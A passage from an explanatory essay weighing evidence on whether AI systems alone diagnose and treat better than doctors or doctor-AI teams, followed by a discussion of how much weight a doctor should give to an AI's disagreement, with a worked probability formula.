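Their case rests partly on the pooled experiments in which people using an AI that outperformed them did worse than the AI alone, and partly on direct comparisons. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. On 302 of those cases, twenty internal medicine doctors did so 15.9% of the time. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that in 159 simulated consultations, Google's AMIE, a medical LLM, chose appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care doctors. A Microsoft system solved about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as doctors did, but the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

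In one trial involving real treatment, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days with standard care. This is stronger evidence than results from written cases, though it concerns one narrow task.

Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that LLMs can behave unpredictably under adversarial testing, and that a few recent studies found that doctors did as well as AI or better. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Two of the four also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Those interests are a reason to want independent trials, though they don't make the argument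 wrong.

In an interview with Southwick (2026), Ezekiel Emanuel explains the reasoning using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The earlier model of review supports him. A doctor who corrects half of that AI's errors improves the results only if they overturn fewer than about one in 2,000 of its correct outputs, and few reviewers are likely to overturn so few.

However, the argument applies to a doctor who reviews everything and has the last word, and hospitals can combine doctors and AI in other ways. In a study by Zöller and colleagues, using software to merge one doctor's answers with an LLM's improved results even for LLMs that outperformed the average doctor, though newer models might benefit less. Emanuel and his co-authors also cite chess, where AI alone had overtaken the best human–AI teams by 2017. But unlike a chess program, which has the full position, a medical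 system may lack facts about the patient, such as swollen ankles.

Emanuel's conclusion depends on AI alone doing better in live care, on the outcomes that matter to patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol calls this unproven. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji notes that better performance on a measurable step often fails to improve patients' health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, in which an LLM improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. Clinicians still made the decisions, so the trial did not test AI alone, but it does show why higher scores for treatment plans are not enough to establish that patients do better.

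John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, answered differently. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he said that nobody with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Patients' preferences matter, but they don't show which form of care is more accurate.

Emanuel blames the lack of real-world evidence partly on rules for liability, approval and payment that assume a doctor is in charge. Pilots like Utah's could help provide that evidence, but they would have to measure something other than how often the AI agrees with doctors. Measuring agreement assumes the doctor is correct, so it counts against the AI whenever the AI is right and the doctor is wrong, and it can never show that an AI is better than doctors.

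### Does an AI's disagreement count like a colleague's?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Many hold that people should become less confident when they learn that a peer disagrees with them. For example, if two doctors are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and they disagree, neither can tell from their track records which of them is wrong.

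In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel considered whether AI could give second opinions in this sense and proposed a "rule of disagreement". Under this rule, the doctor can proceed if the AI confirms their diagnosis, but asks another human for a second opinion if the AI's diagnosis conflicts with theirs. This saves colleagues' time in most cases and leaves people responsible for settling disagreements.

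Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand replied that agreement needs justification as much as disagreement does. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with correlated errors, the rule would send the 82 disagreements to a second doctor but miss the 49 cases in which the clinician and the machine were both wrong. If the clinician saw the AI's answer first and tended to accept it, the two would disagree less often and the rule would catch even fewer errors.

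The second doctor may also make the first doctor's mistake. When Van Winkel and colleagues showed radiologists cancers that another radiologist had missed, the radiologists often missed them too. In such cases, the two doctors could outvote a correct AI system.

How much weight an AI's disagreement deserves depends on how reliable it is for that kind of patient. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the doctor with probability *c*, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree on a yes-or-no question is

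*a*(1 − *c*) / [*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*c*]

If a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, there is a 69% chance that the AI is right. The doctor would do better to follow the AI if there were no time to find out more. But if the AI is right only 60% of the time for patients like this one, that chance drops to 27%. A doctor can often guess where a colleague is weak, but may know only the average accuracy of an AI system.

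The claim that AI is not a peer could mean that its disagreement carries less information than a colleague's. The evidence contradicts this as a general claim, since adding one of the two best LLMs to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. The claim could also mean that an AI system cannot take responsibility for its opinion or reliably give its reasons. That is easier to defend, but it does not show that a doctor may ignore the output. A blood test cannot take responsibility for its result or explain it either, but a doctor who suspects pneumonia in the breathless woman would reconsider if her test for heart failure came back high. The test is useful because someone has measured how often it is wrong, and in which patients.
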